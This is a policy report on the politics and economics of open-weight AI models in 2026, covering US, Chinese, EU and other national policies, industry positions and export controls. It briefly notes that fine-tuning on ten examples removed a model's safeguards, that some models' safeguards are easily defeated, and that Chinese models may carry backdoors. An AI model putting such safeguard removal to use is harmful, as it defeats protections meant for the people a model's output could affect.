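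How hard it is to remove a model depends on how deeply a company has built it into its products. DoorDash told the committees that it could move most of its uses to another model almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. The company would have to repeat any fine-tuning and check that the rest of the system still worked. That takes real effort, but the committees' comparison with Huawei still seems strained, because replacing a model doesn't require removing equipment from radio masts. Their argument that models are harder to find than equipment is more convincing.

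Cursor told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", although no law required it to, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX bought Cursor in August and develops its own Grok models, so Cursor had a replacement and a commercial reason to use it. Airbnb and DoorDash have no sister company that develops frontier models, and a ban would leave them to choose between American closed models that cost more and American open models that rank below the Chinese ones.

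## The American effort to produce competing open models

American companies that want to stop using Chinese open-weight models need American ones good enough to replace them. Since July 2025 the US government has officially encouraged developers to publish open-weight models, but it has paid for little of the work. Most of the money comes from companies that expect free models to help them sell something else, above all Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them.

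### The AI Action Plan and what agencies did with it

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the Trump administration argued that open models could become global standards in business and research and therefore have "geostrategic value". The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for leading American open models but lets each developer decide whether to publish its weights. Some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared, according to Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025).

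The plan's steps are modest, and most concern access to computing power. A company that needs thousands of chips often has to sign a long contract with a large cloud provider, which few start-ups or universities can afford. The administration wanted to develop markets for computing power like those for commodities, where buyers can pay for immediate use or fix a price for later. It also wanted to expand a national pool of computing and data for researchers, write a new research strategy, and have the NTIA help smaller businesses adopt open models. None of these steps funds the training of a model that could compete with the best Chinese ones.

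The National Science Foundation has made the clearest financial commitment. In 2025 it announced that it would give $75 million, and Nvidia another $77 million, to OMAI, a project in which Ai2 builds fully open models for scientists. The project's cluster of Nvidia B300 chips was running by May 2026.

Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes into exploratory work rather than the final model. Closed developers don't publish the results of that work, so others have to repeat it, whereas Ai2 does publish them. The estimate helps justify Ai2's own funding, but it also explains how $152 million could benefit more than one developer. An early product, Molmo 2, works with images and video, and its 8-billion-parameter version beat the original 72-billion-parameter Molmo on key tests. Models of this size are useful to scientists but would not replace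 Kimi K3.

The Energy Department followed on 7 August 2026 with the Genesis Open Models Initiative, also for science. Arcee AI, an American start-up, is leading development of the first model, Genesis-Science-1, with help from scientists at the national laboratories, according to the company's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026). Arcee's largest earlier model has 400 billion parameters, a seventh as many as Kimi K3.

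The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) invited outsiders to contribute data, tests and base models, and gave the first applicants one week to apply. It requires contributed models to have "transparent provenance". This could exclude many models, because most of the large open models that American developers made in 2026 were based on Chinese ones. The department did not announce a budget for the initiative.

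Later in August the White House listed 15 technologies as critical to national security. The list included crypto but not open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). The omission suggests that open weights had not become a priority in their own right, though it does not reverse the Action Plan.

### Who pays for American open models

Companies fund most American releases, but their reasons differ. The last column below is partly an inference from how each developer makes money.

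| Developer | Open models | Who pays | What the developer can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) | OpenAI, from investment and sales of closed models | Users who might otherwise choose a competitor's open model |
| Nvidia | Nemotron family | Nvidia, from chip sales | More demand for its chips |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Meta, mainly from advertising | Improvements by outside developers, and less dependence on other companies' models |
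| Ai2 | Olmo and Molmo | Donors, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia | Research that others can reproduce |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling (July 2026) | Investors | Customers for its fine-tuning service |
| Arcee AI | Trinity family, and Genesis-Science-1 in development | Investors, with support from the Energy Department | Customers who want to run models themselves |

Nvidia gains because free models leave customers with more money for chips. As a hypothetical example, if processing a million tokens takes $2 of computing, a closed developer might charge $10, leaving $8 to cover its research and profit. If several hosts offered an equally good open model, competition might push the price down to $2.50. If customers then used twice as many tokens, they would pay for $4 of computing instead of $2, while the closed developer would lose its $8. A chipmaker and a company that sells access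 to models can therefore disagree about open weights.

Nvidia also has reasons not to want closed developers to fail. They are among its largest customers, and they buy its chips with money from investors who hope for future profits. NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests* reports that the release of Kimi K3 made investors doubt the billions going into data centres. DeepSeek-R1 had earlier cut Nvidia's market value by a record amount. Nvidia therefore gains most from open models that attract new users and less from those that make existing work cheaper. American open models also suit it better than Chinese ones, whose developers may move to Huawei's chips.

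In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave the site open, The Next Web reported. The purchase would give the leading American chipmaker control of the main site where people download Chinese weights. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep those weights available, because many people who download them run them on its chips. But it depends on Washington for permission to sell chips to China, which might make it more willing than an independent Hugging Face to remove a model if officials asked.

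OpenAI has more to lose from open models than Meta does, and it limits the risk by keeping its strongest models closed. Its gpt-oss models can attract customers who insist on running a model themselves and would not have bought access to a closed one. Meta does not depend on selling access to models, so it gives up less revenue by publishing weights. Hedlin cites Muse Glimmer as an example of a model small enough to run on a personal device.

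Start-ups that publish their weights have no such business to support them. Hedlin writes that some report difficulty raising capital because investors think less of a company that gives away its main product. One exception is Reflection AI, which plans to build large open models and raised $2 billion in October 2025 from investors including Nvidia.

### The letter of July 2026

Nvidia and Microsoft led the industry's campaign against restrictions after Kimi K3 appeared (Fortune, 2026). Their open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), makes economic and security arguments.

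The signatories' economic case is stronger. They argue that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and use a cheap model for tasks that do not need the best one. They also expect more competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers, and less risk of customers being locked into one supplier. The prices of Chinese models and the ways people use them already support much of this case.

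On security, the signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also compare open weights to open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. The comparison is weak on repair, because nobody can read through a model's weights and correct a dangerous ability the way a programmer can often find and fix a faulty line of code. Outside researchers can still test an open model more thoroughly than a closed one.

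The letter's signatories ask the government to provide computing power, shared training data and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They do not mention China or limit this last request to American models. Following their advice would also leave the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen available to American companies, including DoorDash, one of the signatories.

The letter appeared two days after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude. The signatories defend distillation as a common technique but accept that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern, which they say calls for targeted legal and commercial measures. This wording let OpenAI sign even though it had accused DeepSeek of distillation in February.

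OpenAI and Google were not among the letter's first 25 signatories but joined within a day. Amazon joined later. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists 235 signatories by 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 a day later. They include chipmakers, cloud companies, investors, security companies and businesses that use AI. OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing, because the letter does not commit anyone to publish a model. Both companies have published smaller models that a broad restriction might have covered.

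Anthropic did not sign, but neither did Ai2 and Thinking Machines, which publish their weights, so its absence does not by itself prove that it opposes open weights. Its September article on GLM-5.3 does show why it sees the matter differently from the signatories. In it, the company warned that the model had advanced cyber capabilities and safeguards that simple techniques could defeat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not support a blanket ban on open weights. He has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models, NDTV Profit reports.

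A common review could still burden open models more than closed ones. The developer of a closed model could respond to a poor result by adding filters, while the developer of an open model would have to show that the weights were acceptable even without safeguards. For a very capable model, a strict review might therefore have the same effect as a ban on releasing the weights. That would benefit Anthropic commercially, since it sells access to closed models. But the technical difference between open and closed models is real, and a review that ignored it would do little to prevent misuse.

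### Open models and the White House safety tests

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order to set up a voluntary review in which advanced models are tested before release. The review does not cover open models. An earlier draft required a 90-day review, but the White House replaced it with a voluntary 30-day window after industry objected, according to The Next Web.

Officials presented the resulting framework to AI companies on 4 August. Bloomberg, in the article carried by NDTV Profit, reported that Chinese open-weight models would not be subject to testing. Forlini (2026) reported that day that the White House had decided not to publish the framework, so there is no official text to confirm Bloomberg's report. All accounts of the framework come from people whom officials briefed.

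Those accounts agree that Chinese models are outside the framework, but they also show that American open models are exempt too. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Cooperation is also voluntary, and Washington could hardly expect it from Moonshot or Alibaba. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

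The government still tests some Chinese models despite the exemption. The Action Plan directed CAISI to examine them for censorship and Chinese Communist Party talking points, and CAISI has since tested the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3 and two GLM models. The government can test any published model without the developer's permission, but it has no chance to test a Chinese model before everyone else can download it.

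The US government asks American companies with closed models to submit them for testing before release. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, relayed American reports that the tests focus on cybersecurity and attack capabilities, and that the White House and the developers may interpret "state-of-the-art" differently. The scheme is voluntary, but Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, and that some in the industry saw risks in releasing a model without a review.

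The framework exempts American developers of open models for now. Officials told companies at the same meeting that they might extend it to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. If the purpose is to prevent misuse, extending it would make more sense than the exemption, because testing before release matters most when the developer cannot withdraw the model afterwards. But the framework would still cover only American developers.

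### A bill without a budget, and proposals with one

Congress has also supported American open models without committing much money. Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, H.R. 10152, on 27 August 2026. A House subcommittee approved it on 1 September and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee.

The bill would direct the Commerce Department to identify barriers to the adoption of American open models and work with companies to remove them. The department would also assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries and publish reports comparing those models with American ones on cost, performance and adoption. Rep. Gabe Evans (2026) lists data security, censorship, weak safeguards and help with chemical or biological weapons among the risks to assess. He mentions no funding for training models or ban on using Chinese ones.

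To qualify for support, a model must come from Americans and not from a covered nation or an entity it controls. It isn't clear from Evans's summary how the Commerce Department would treat an American company's fine-tuned version of Qwen. Global Times' *GT Voice* calls the bill a double standard because it promotes American open models while publicising only the risks of foreign ones. The criticism is fair of the risk reports, since an American open model can also help an attacker. But the comparison of cost and performance might embarrass American developers if Chinese models continue to do better.

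Lambert's ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models, asks for something more concrete: at least one American laboratory with more than 10,000 leading-edge chips for training open models. A rough calculation shows what that could achieve. Assume that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, that training uses 40% of this capacity, and that 18% of a year's computing goes into the final model, which is the remainder after Ai2's estimate for exploratory work. That is about 5.7 million seconds of training, so the final model would receive

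10⁴ × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (5.7 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The ATOM proposal calls for about as much computing as the largest known Chinese training runs. That is enough to produce a serious competitor, though computing alone does not guarantee a good model. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the proposal's 10,000 chips would cost about $263 million a year, before salaries and data, which is more than the whole OMAI award.

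Hedlin wants the government to spend far more, through an advance market commitment. The government would set standards for performance and safety and promise to pay any American developer whose open model met them. It would pay only on delivery, so taxpayers would not pay for failed attempts, and developers could use the promise to raise private money. Hedlin thinks the commitment would have to be tens of billions of dollars. Even $20 billion would be more than 130 times the OMAI award.

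He also suggests that agencies favour secure American open models when they buy AI, and that closed developers sell American open-weight laboratories the right to distil their models. Distillation could save those laboratories much of the cost of post-training. But it would help them build a free competitor to the closed developer's own models, so the developer would presumably refuse or ask a very high price.

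### Would American open models make the world safer?

Hedlin argues for this spending on the grounds that better American models would displace Chinese ones with weaker safeguards. American open models can attract users, as gpt-oss did in its size class, and companies that rent hosted models switch quickly. For Airbnb or DoorDash, an equally good American model would reduce the risk of hidden backdoors and political bias, as well as their dependence on Chinese developers for future versions.

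Criminals could keep using Chinese models after everyone else had moved to American ones, because the weights would remain available. An attacker could choose whichever model was most useful. The person who attacked South Korean financial companies used DeepSeek, GLM and the American Grok. Replacing Chinese models with American ones therefore protects lawful users better than it protects the victims of misuse.

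The objection that American releases add to what everyone can download is strongest when those releases succeed. An American model much better than Kimi K3 could win over K3's users, but it would also be the most capable model that an attacker could run in private. Safeguards that users can remove do not solve this problem. A model no better than K3 would give attackers little new, but K3's users would have little reason to switch to it.

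Developers could escape the dilemma by making models better at ordinary work but not at dangerous work. Hedlin proposes research on removing cyber and biological capabilities from open models. This looks feasible for some biological knowledge, which most customers do not need and developers can filter out of the training data. Removing cyber capabilities is harder, because a model that writes and repairs software well has many of the skills needed to break into it. The July letter's signatories also want nearly the opposite, arguing that defenders need open models with capabilities comparable to those of attackers.

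American releases could also help Chinese developers, who built many of their early models on Llama and could learn from a stronger successor. Hedlin sees an advantage in sharing safety methods with them, and compares this to American help with nuclear safety in the Soviet Union and Russia. Chinese companies might well adopt a cheap method that did not weaken their models, since Tencent and Moonshot have already tried to reduce their models' offensive cyber skills. That would make the models people use safer even if American developers won back few users, and it would cost much less than tens of billions of dollars.

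## Europe, South Korea and other countries that build or rely on open models

Few countries outside the United States and China can train a leading AI model, but many can adapt one whose weights are public. A restriction on open weights could therefore harm them more than their small share of releases suggests. The European Union regulates open models directly, while South Korea, India and several others mostly fund their own models.

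### What the EU's AI Act requires of open models

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Gomes notes that the European Commission's rough test for such a model is 10²³ FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, images or video. The compute threshold is low, since by the usual approximation a model with 7 billion parameters reaches it after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens.

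Article 53 of the Act gives these developers four duties:

- keep technical documentation that regulators can ask to see;
- give information to companies that build the model into their products;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the material used for training.

The first two duties do not apply if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information about use under a free and open-source licence. Such a developer also does not have to appoint a representative in the EU if it is based outside it. The other two duties remain because published weights do not show what the developer trained on or whether it respected copyright.

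The waiver ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this risk above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, which is a rough substitute for capability, but a developer can try to rebut the presumption. The waiver is limited because openness makes a model easier to inspect but does not make a dangerous ability less dangerous. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by attacking it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act does not forbid publishing the weights, but protection against theft means little once anyone can download the model, and the developer may not hear about incidents it would have to report.

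These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order the developer to reduce risks, and restrict the model's availability on the EU market or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

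A recall would not reach the copies people already have, and the Commission might struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese start-up with few assets in Europe. A decision against a model could still persuade European cloud companies and public bodies to drop it.

### The rules applied to Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3

The French company Mistral AI offered its largest model, Mistral Large 4, through an API on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The licence, a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, lets people train the model further and use it commercially, but anyone offering it to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral.

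That condition probably disqualifies Mistral from the waiver. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission does not consider a licence free and open-source if some uses require a separate commercial licence. Mistral would then have to meet all four duties, however much compute it used.

It is less clear whether Large 4 counts as a systemic risk, and news.at found no classification in Mistral's documents. The model has about one trillion parameters, of which about 52 billion are active at once, so it would reach the threshold after

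10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 5.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.2 × 10¹³, or 32 trillion, tokens.

Developers of other large models have used between about 15 and 40 trillion training tokens, so Mistral Large 4 could be on either side of the 10²⁵-operation line. Mistral has enough computing power to cross it. The company trained its previous model, Mistral Large 3, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 3,000 of them would reach 10²⁵ in about 96 days.

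Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably wouldn't get a waiver either, because its licence requires large resellers to sign an agreement with the company. With about 104 billion active parameters, K3 reaches the EU threshold after training on 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained the much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion. Unless it used barely more text for K3, the law presumes that K3 poses a systemic risk, although the model's training compute is far below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in China's own draft. The Commission could then ask Moonshot what it has done about the weak safeguards that government testers found.

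DeepSeek V3.2 would fare better than either. Its developer released it under the ordinary MIT licence, and Epoch AI estimates that its training compute was less than half the threshold. A European company that charges resellers therefore gets less relief from the EU's rules than a Chinese company that shares its model for free. The waiver is meant to reward free sharing wherever the developer is based, but it does little to help Europe get its own supplier.

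A foreign developer could also try to avoid the Act by excluding Europe in its licence. Meta did something similar with Llama 4, whose licence withholds rights from companies based in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, a European company that built such a model into a product anyway could become responsible for the developer's duties.

Gomes points out that under the Act, people who alter a model take on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of a third of the compute used to train the original model. Removing safeguards takes far less compute. Researchers led by Qi removed them from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. A European who does this to a model and republishes it may fall under other rules, but the Act's provisions on general-purpose models would mostly not apply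 to them.

### Why a European company publishes weights

Mistral has become more protective of its models. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* describes the company's whole previous generation of models, including the 675-billion-parameter Large 3, as free to use under the Apache 2.0 licence. Moonshot similarly tightened its terms between Kimi K2 and K3. Both companies seem to want the attention that open weights bring without letting cloud companies keep all the revenue.

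By Mistral's own account, Large 4 scores higher than any other Western open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index, but Chinese open models score higher still. Mistral also competes with American closed models that are stronger than all of these. It therefore cannot win users by having the best free model, but it can offer banks and ministries a model that comes from a European company and that they can run in their own buildings. If the model were closed, Mistral would lose the second of these advantages.

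Publishing its models' weights has also made Mistral a supplier to governments that want a model in their own language. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, which draws on an index of national models, counts six such projects built wholly or partly on Mistral's models, including Denmark's Danish Foundation Models, Bulgaria's BgGPT and Poland's PLLuM. The article predicts that many national projects will have to find another base if Meta keeps its future frontier models closed. Mistral and Alibaba would both be obvious candidates.

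This strategy has not deterred investors. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in what it calls the largest equity round of any European technology company. Samsung Electronics of South Korea led the round. American open-weight start-ups have complained that investors shun them, but Mistral also sells services and licences, and its customers may value its nationality as much as the openness of its models.

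Mistral, Europe's best-known advocate of open weights, is cautious about cyber capabilities. It says that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious requests concerning cyberattacks in its own tests, the highest rate the company measured for an open model. That figure applies to the model as released, before anyone has tried to remove the refusals, and Mistral concedes that the model could still make real attacks easier. The company gives a specialised security version only to selected partners such as Orange Cyberdefense.

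### Five national programmes

Governments that pay for a national model can have a developer train one from scratch or adapt someone else's published model. The table shows the situation in early 2026.

| Programme | Main goal | Public money or computing | Models | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's foundation-model competition | Domestic models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best | About 530 billion won planned, much of it as chips and data | K-EXAONE, A.X K1, Solar Open | From scratch, as a condition of entry |
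| Switzerland's Apertus | A model whose data and methods anyone can check | Alps, a public supercomputer | Apertus, with 8 or 70 billion parameters | From scratch |
| United Arab Emirates | A place among leading developers, and better Arabic | State-funded institutes | Falcon, K2 Think | Falcon from scratch; the first K2 Think from Qwen |
| India's IndiaAI Mission | Domestic models for India's languages | About 104 billion rupees for the whole mission, including subsidised chips | Sarvam 105B | From scratch, after an earlier model based on Mistral's |
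| Singapore's SEA-LION | Better handling of South-East Asian languages | S$70 million for the wider programme | SEA-LION v4 | Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen |

South Korea is the strictest about where its models come from. Its science ministry chose five teams in August 2025 and planned to drop some of them at regular reviews. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, because Naver had used weights from Qwen in the part of its model that processes images. That month an executive at a rival company accused another contestant, the start-up Upstage, of deriving its model from one of Zhipu's. Upstage presented its training records in public, and the executive apologised. A government that makes origin a condition of funding needs a way to verify it, and a company can prove its case much more easily if it has kept intermediate versions of its model.

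Switzerland set out to build a model that others can examine, rather than one that matches the leading models. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German, and published the data and code along with the weights. Training the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, took roughly 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A small rich country can evidently afford a training run of this size, though Apertus remains well behind the best Chinese open models.

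In Singapore, by contrast, the state-backed organisation AI Singapore trained its first small SEA-LION models from scratch, then switched to American base models and later added Qwen. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens of regional text takes about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.3% of the compute used to train Apertus. Training from scratch is hard to justify for a country that mainly wants a model to understand Malay or Thai.

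Developers in India and the Emirates have both adapted foreign models and trained their own. The Indian start-up Sarvam AI based a 2025 model on Mistral Small and later trained its own 105-billion-parameter model on subsidised chips. In Abu Dhabi, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and its partners built the first K2 Think, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2, on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. For the second version they used a base model that the university had trained. Imported models seem to have helped both countries learn the work and get something useful early.

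Some countries have found Chinese weights in models they regarded as their own. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that people who looked at the configuration files of Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, found that it was based on DeepSeek V3. The Japanese government had helped to pay for it through Geniac, its national AI programme, which also supported a model that the company Abeja built on Qwen. Adaptation can produce a good Japanese model cheaply, so neither case shows that the money was badly spent. But a government that subsidises a national model to gain independence should know which weights it starts from.

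### What these countries gain from open weights

Most countries lack the chips to train a large model. Gomes cites a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had regions with the specialised chips that AI needs. China and the United States together had 49 such regions, and the rest of the world had 52. The largest clusters are even more concentrated, with about three-quarters of their total performance in the United States and about 15% in China, according to Epoch AI. A country that uses weights published by others can skip the most expensive step, which is training the model.

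The gap may shrink as AI gets cheaper. The price of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. But Gomes argues that what has fallen is mostly the cost of using already-trained models. A country that buys cheap access to a model through an API doesn't gain the ability to train one or control over the one it uses.

Language is the most practical reason to want the weights. Commercial developers put most of their effort into languages with many paying customers, and a ministry of education cannot wait for an American company to improve its model's Romansh. With the weights, a local university can train the model further on its own texts. Mistral says that Large 4 handles more than 160 languages, so the need for such training is shrinking for widely spoken languages, but a model can be fluent in a language without knowing local law or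 school curricula.

Governments also want to control their data. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* gives the example of a federal judge in New York who, in January 2026, ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with users' identities removed, to news organisations that were suing it. OpenAI could comply because the conversations were on its servers. If a foreign ministry used ChatGPT, a court in another country could order OpenAI to hand over the ministry's questions. If the ministry ran an open-weight model on its own machines, OpenAI would have nothing to hand over. Hardware that can run such models is also becoming more common. In May, Nvidia and Microsoft announced laptops that can run models with about 120 billion parameters.

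The American order of June 2026 made a sudden cutoff seem like a real danger. Lawfare describes three announcements made soon afterwards as deliberate responses to the order. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 with a promise of borderless access, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Rio's model appeared within two days of the order, so the city must have been working on it already. The demand existed before the order, though the order may have influenced the timing and advertising of the announcements.

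Open weights only partly protect a country from dependence on foreign suppliers. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* argues that Europeans who adopt Chinese models uncritically replace one dependency with another. Lawfare makes a similar point about poorer countries, comparing the models to the telecoms equipment that Chinese companies supplied to Ethiopia. Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain bargaining power. The comparison fits the cloud services and chips used to run a model better than it fits the weights, because a country that relies on Qwen needs its developer, Alibaba, only for the next version.

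### How China's draft changed the calculation

China's draft export controls of October 2026 would let Beijing interrupt the supply of that next version. According to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Reuters had already reported in early July that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly including a ban on public release. In its introduction to a later paper by Vivek Chilukuri, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS described the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights.

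Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reassures Indian businesses about the DeepSeek and Qwen models they have already downloaded, but considers future releases less certain. He cites Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who thinks new paperwork could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies. Such delays would most hurt countries that have too few chips to run a large model themselves.

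*China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, an Indian Express article by an associate fellow at the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, draws a darker conclusion. It argues that API users remain dependent on a Chinese provider while people who have the weights do not, so Beijing is requiring licences for the channel that gives away its leverage. But the ministry's own criterion, whether technology leaves China, explains the exemption for APIs just as well. The promise of almost automatic licences for open releases also counts against the article's interpretation, at least until officials refuse one.

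The draft would affect the national projects described here less than the debate suggests. SEA-LION v4 and K2 Think started from Qwen models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and DeepSeek V3, the base of Rakuten's model, has 671 billion. All are far below the draft's limit of two trillion parameters, though officials could still apply the draft to a model below the limit through the top-ten test. The limit will also matter more as models grow. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models with five to ten trillion parameters. Countries that want to host the best open model therefore have more reason to worry than those that want a good small one.

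The Takshashila writer advises Indian companies to build products that can switch between models and to use several suppliers, spread across several jurisdictions. The writer also proposes a consortium of companies and governments from India, Europe and the Gulf. It could draw on Mistral's money and experience, the Emirates' capital and energy, and India's engineers and large market. Mistral and Sarvam already work together in the Nemotron Coalition, which develops open models and also includes Perplexity and Thinking Machines. But Nvidia set up that coalition, and the US government decides where Nvidia may sell its chips. A consortium could reduce these countries' dependence on foreign models long before it reduced their dependence on foreign hardware.

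### The price of a joint restriction

If the United States and China agreed to withhold some weights, the loss to other countries would depend mainly on the threshold. The one in China's draft, 10²⁶ FLOP or two trillion parameters, would exempt Mistral Large 4 and all the national models in the table. Singapore could keep adapting small Qwen models and might even keep getting better ones, because developers can distil a large private model into a small one and publish only the small one. If the limit were the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, Mistral might have to keep its next flagship private, and European governments would then lose the main alternative to American and Chinese suppliers. A fixed limit of either kind would cover more models each year as training runs grow.

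These countries would also gain something from a joint restriction. Someone has already used a Chinese open-weight model to attack South Korean financial companies. Smaller countries are no more able than the United States to recall a model's weights, and they usually have fewer security specialists. The South Korean or Polish government could reasonably support limits on the most dangerous models while opposing limits on useful ones.

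In return for accepting a restriction, these countries would probably ask first for dependable access to the withheld models. They could get it through a hosted service that the supplier's government promised not to cut off without notice. Gomes argues that subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more users where their activity can be checked. The buyer could instead run a licensed copy of the weights on servers in its own country, which would protect its data better but give thieves another place to steal the model from. Governments might also want early access to the best closed models for defence. In April 2026 Anthropic itself chose which organisations could use its Mythos Preview model to find vulnerabilities, and a South Korean regulator would presumably like its banks to be entitled to such access.

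These countries would also want a say in the rules. Boston Global Forum's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) summarises an argument by Ruby Scanlon and Chilukuri of CNAS that many countries would rather define AI sovereignty for themselves than accept Washington's definition. If the two largest producers set a threshold above the level of everyone else's current models, it could look fair at first but still stop the others from catching up.

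The promise of access would be hard to believe. The United States cut off Anthropic's foreign users in one evening, and China has drafted rules that would let it hold back new models, though it says it does not intend to. A country with the weights on its own servers does not have to trust either government, and it would need a lot in return for giving up that independence.

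## The US–China talks on AI and the rival international groupings

A joint restriction on open weights would have to start with the United States and China, because their companies make nearly all of the most capable models. The two governments discussed AI repeatedly between September and November 2026. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither side's published accounts mention open weights. Meanwhile, each was gathering partners into its own international group, which gives it a reason to keep supplying models abroad.

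| Event in 2026 | What both governments put in writing | What only one side reported |
|---|---|---|
| Trump and Xi in Washington, 23–25 September | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | An agreement to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (US) |
| Speech by Treasury Secretary Bessent, 10 November | Nothing | Plans to exchange methods for testing models before release (US) |
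| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, 19 November | Nothing on military AI | An agreement that humans take part in military decisions (US) |
| Next round of the dialogue, planned for 27 November | Nothing by 4 December | Nothing by 4 December |

### Two lists from one summit

The presidents had agreed in Beijing in May to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks began in September as part of the trade negotiations, so the same people discuss the dangers of AI and negotiate tariffs. 聯合新聞網 reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the first session, and that officials prepared the next one within the same trade framework.

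After the Washington summit, the two governments published separate lists of results instead of a common text. The American list, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with its next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese list, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), calls it the "AI Dialogue", puts the next exchange "in November", and leaves out the supposed agreement on terminology. Otherwise the two lists match closely. Just before the lists appeared, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. That remains largely true, since the lists commit the two sides only to talk and to set up the channel.

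Neither list defines an incident or specifies who must report one and how quickly. In mid-November the channel was not yet working, and senior officials were still contacting each other directly, according to a Reuters report relayed by VOA (2026). Progress has been slow outside AI too. The Chinese list promised a military memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but in November the two armed forces were still working on it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

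The channel would be less useful for open-weight models than for closed ones, because neither government could shut down privately held copies. A warning would still give the other side's defenders more time.

### Test methods and military decisions

Bessent went further than the September lists in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a reprint of a news report. He also spoke of keeping human judgment in command of the technology.

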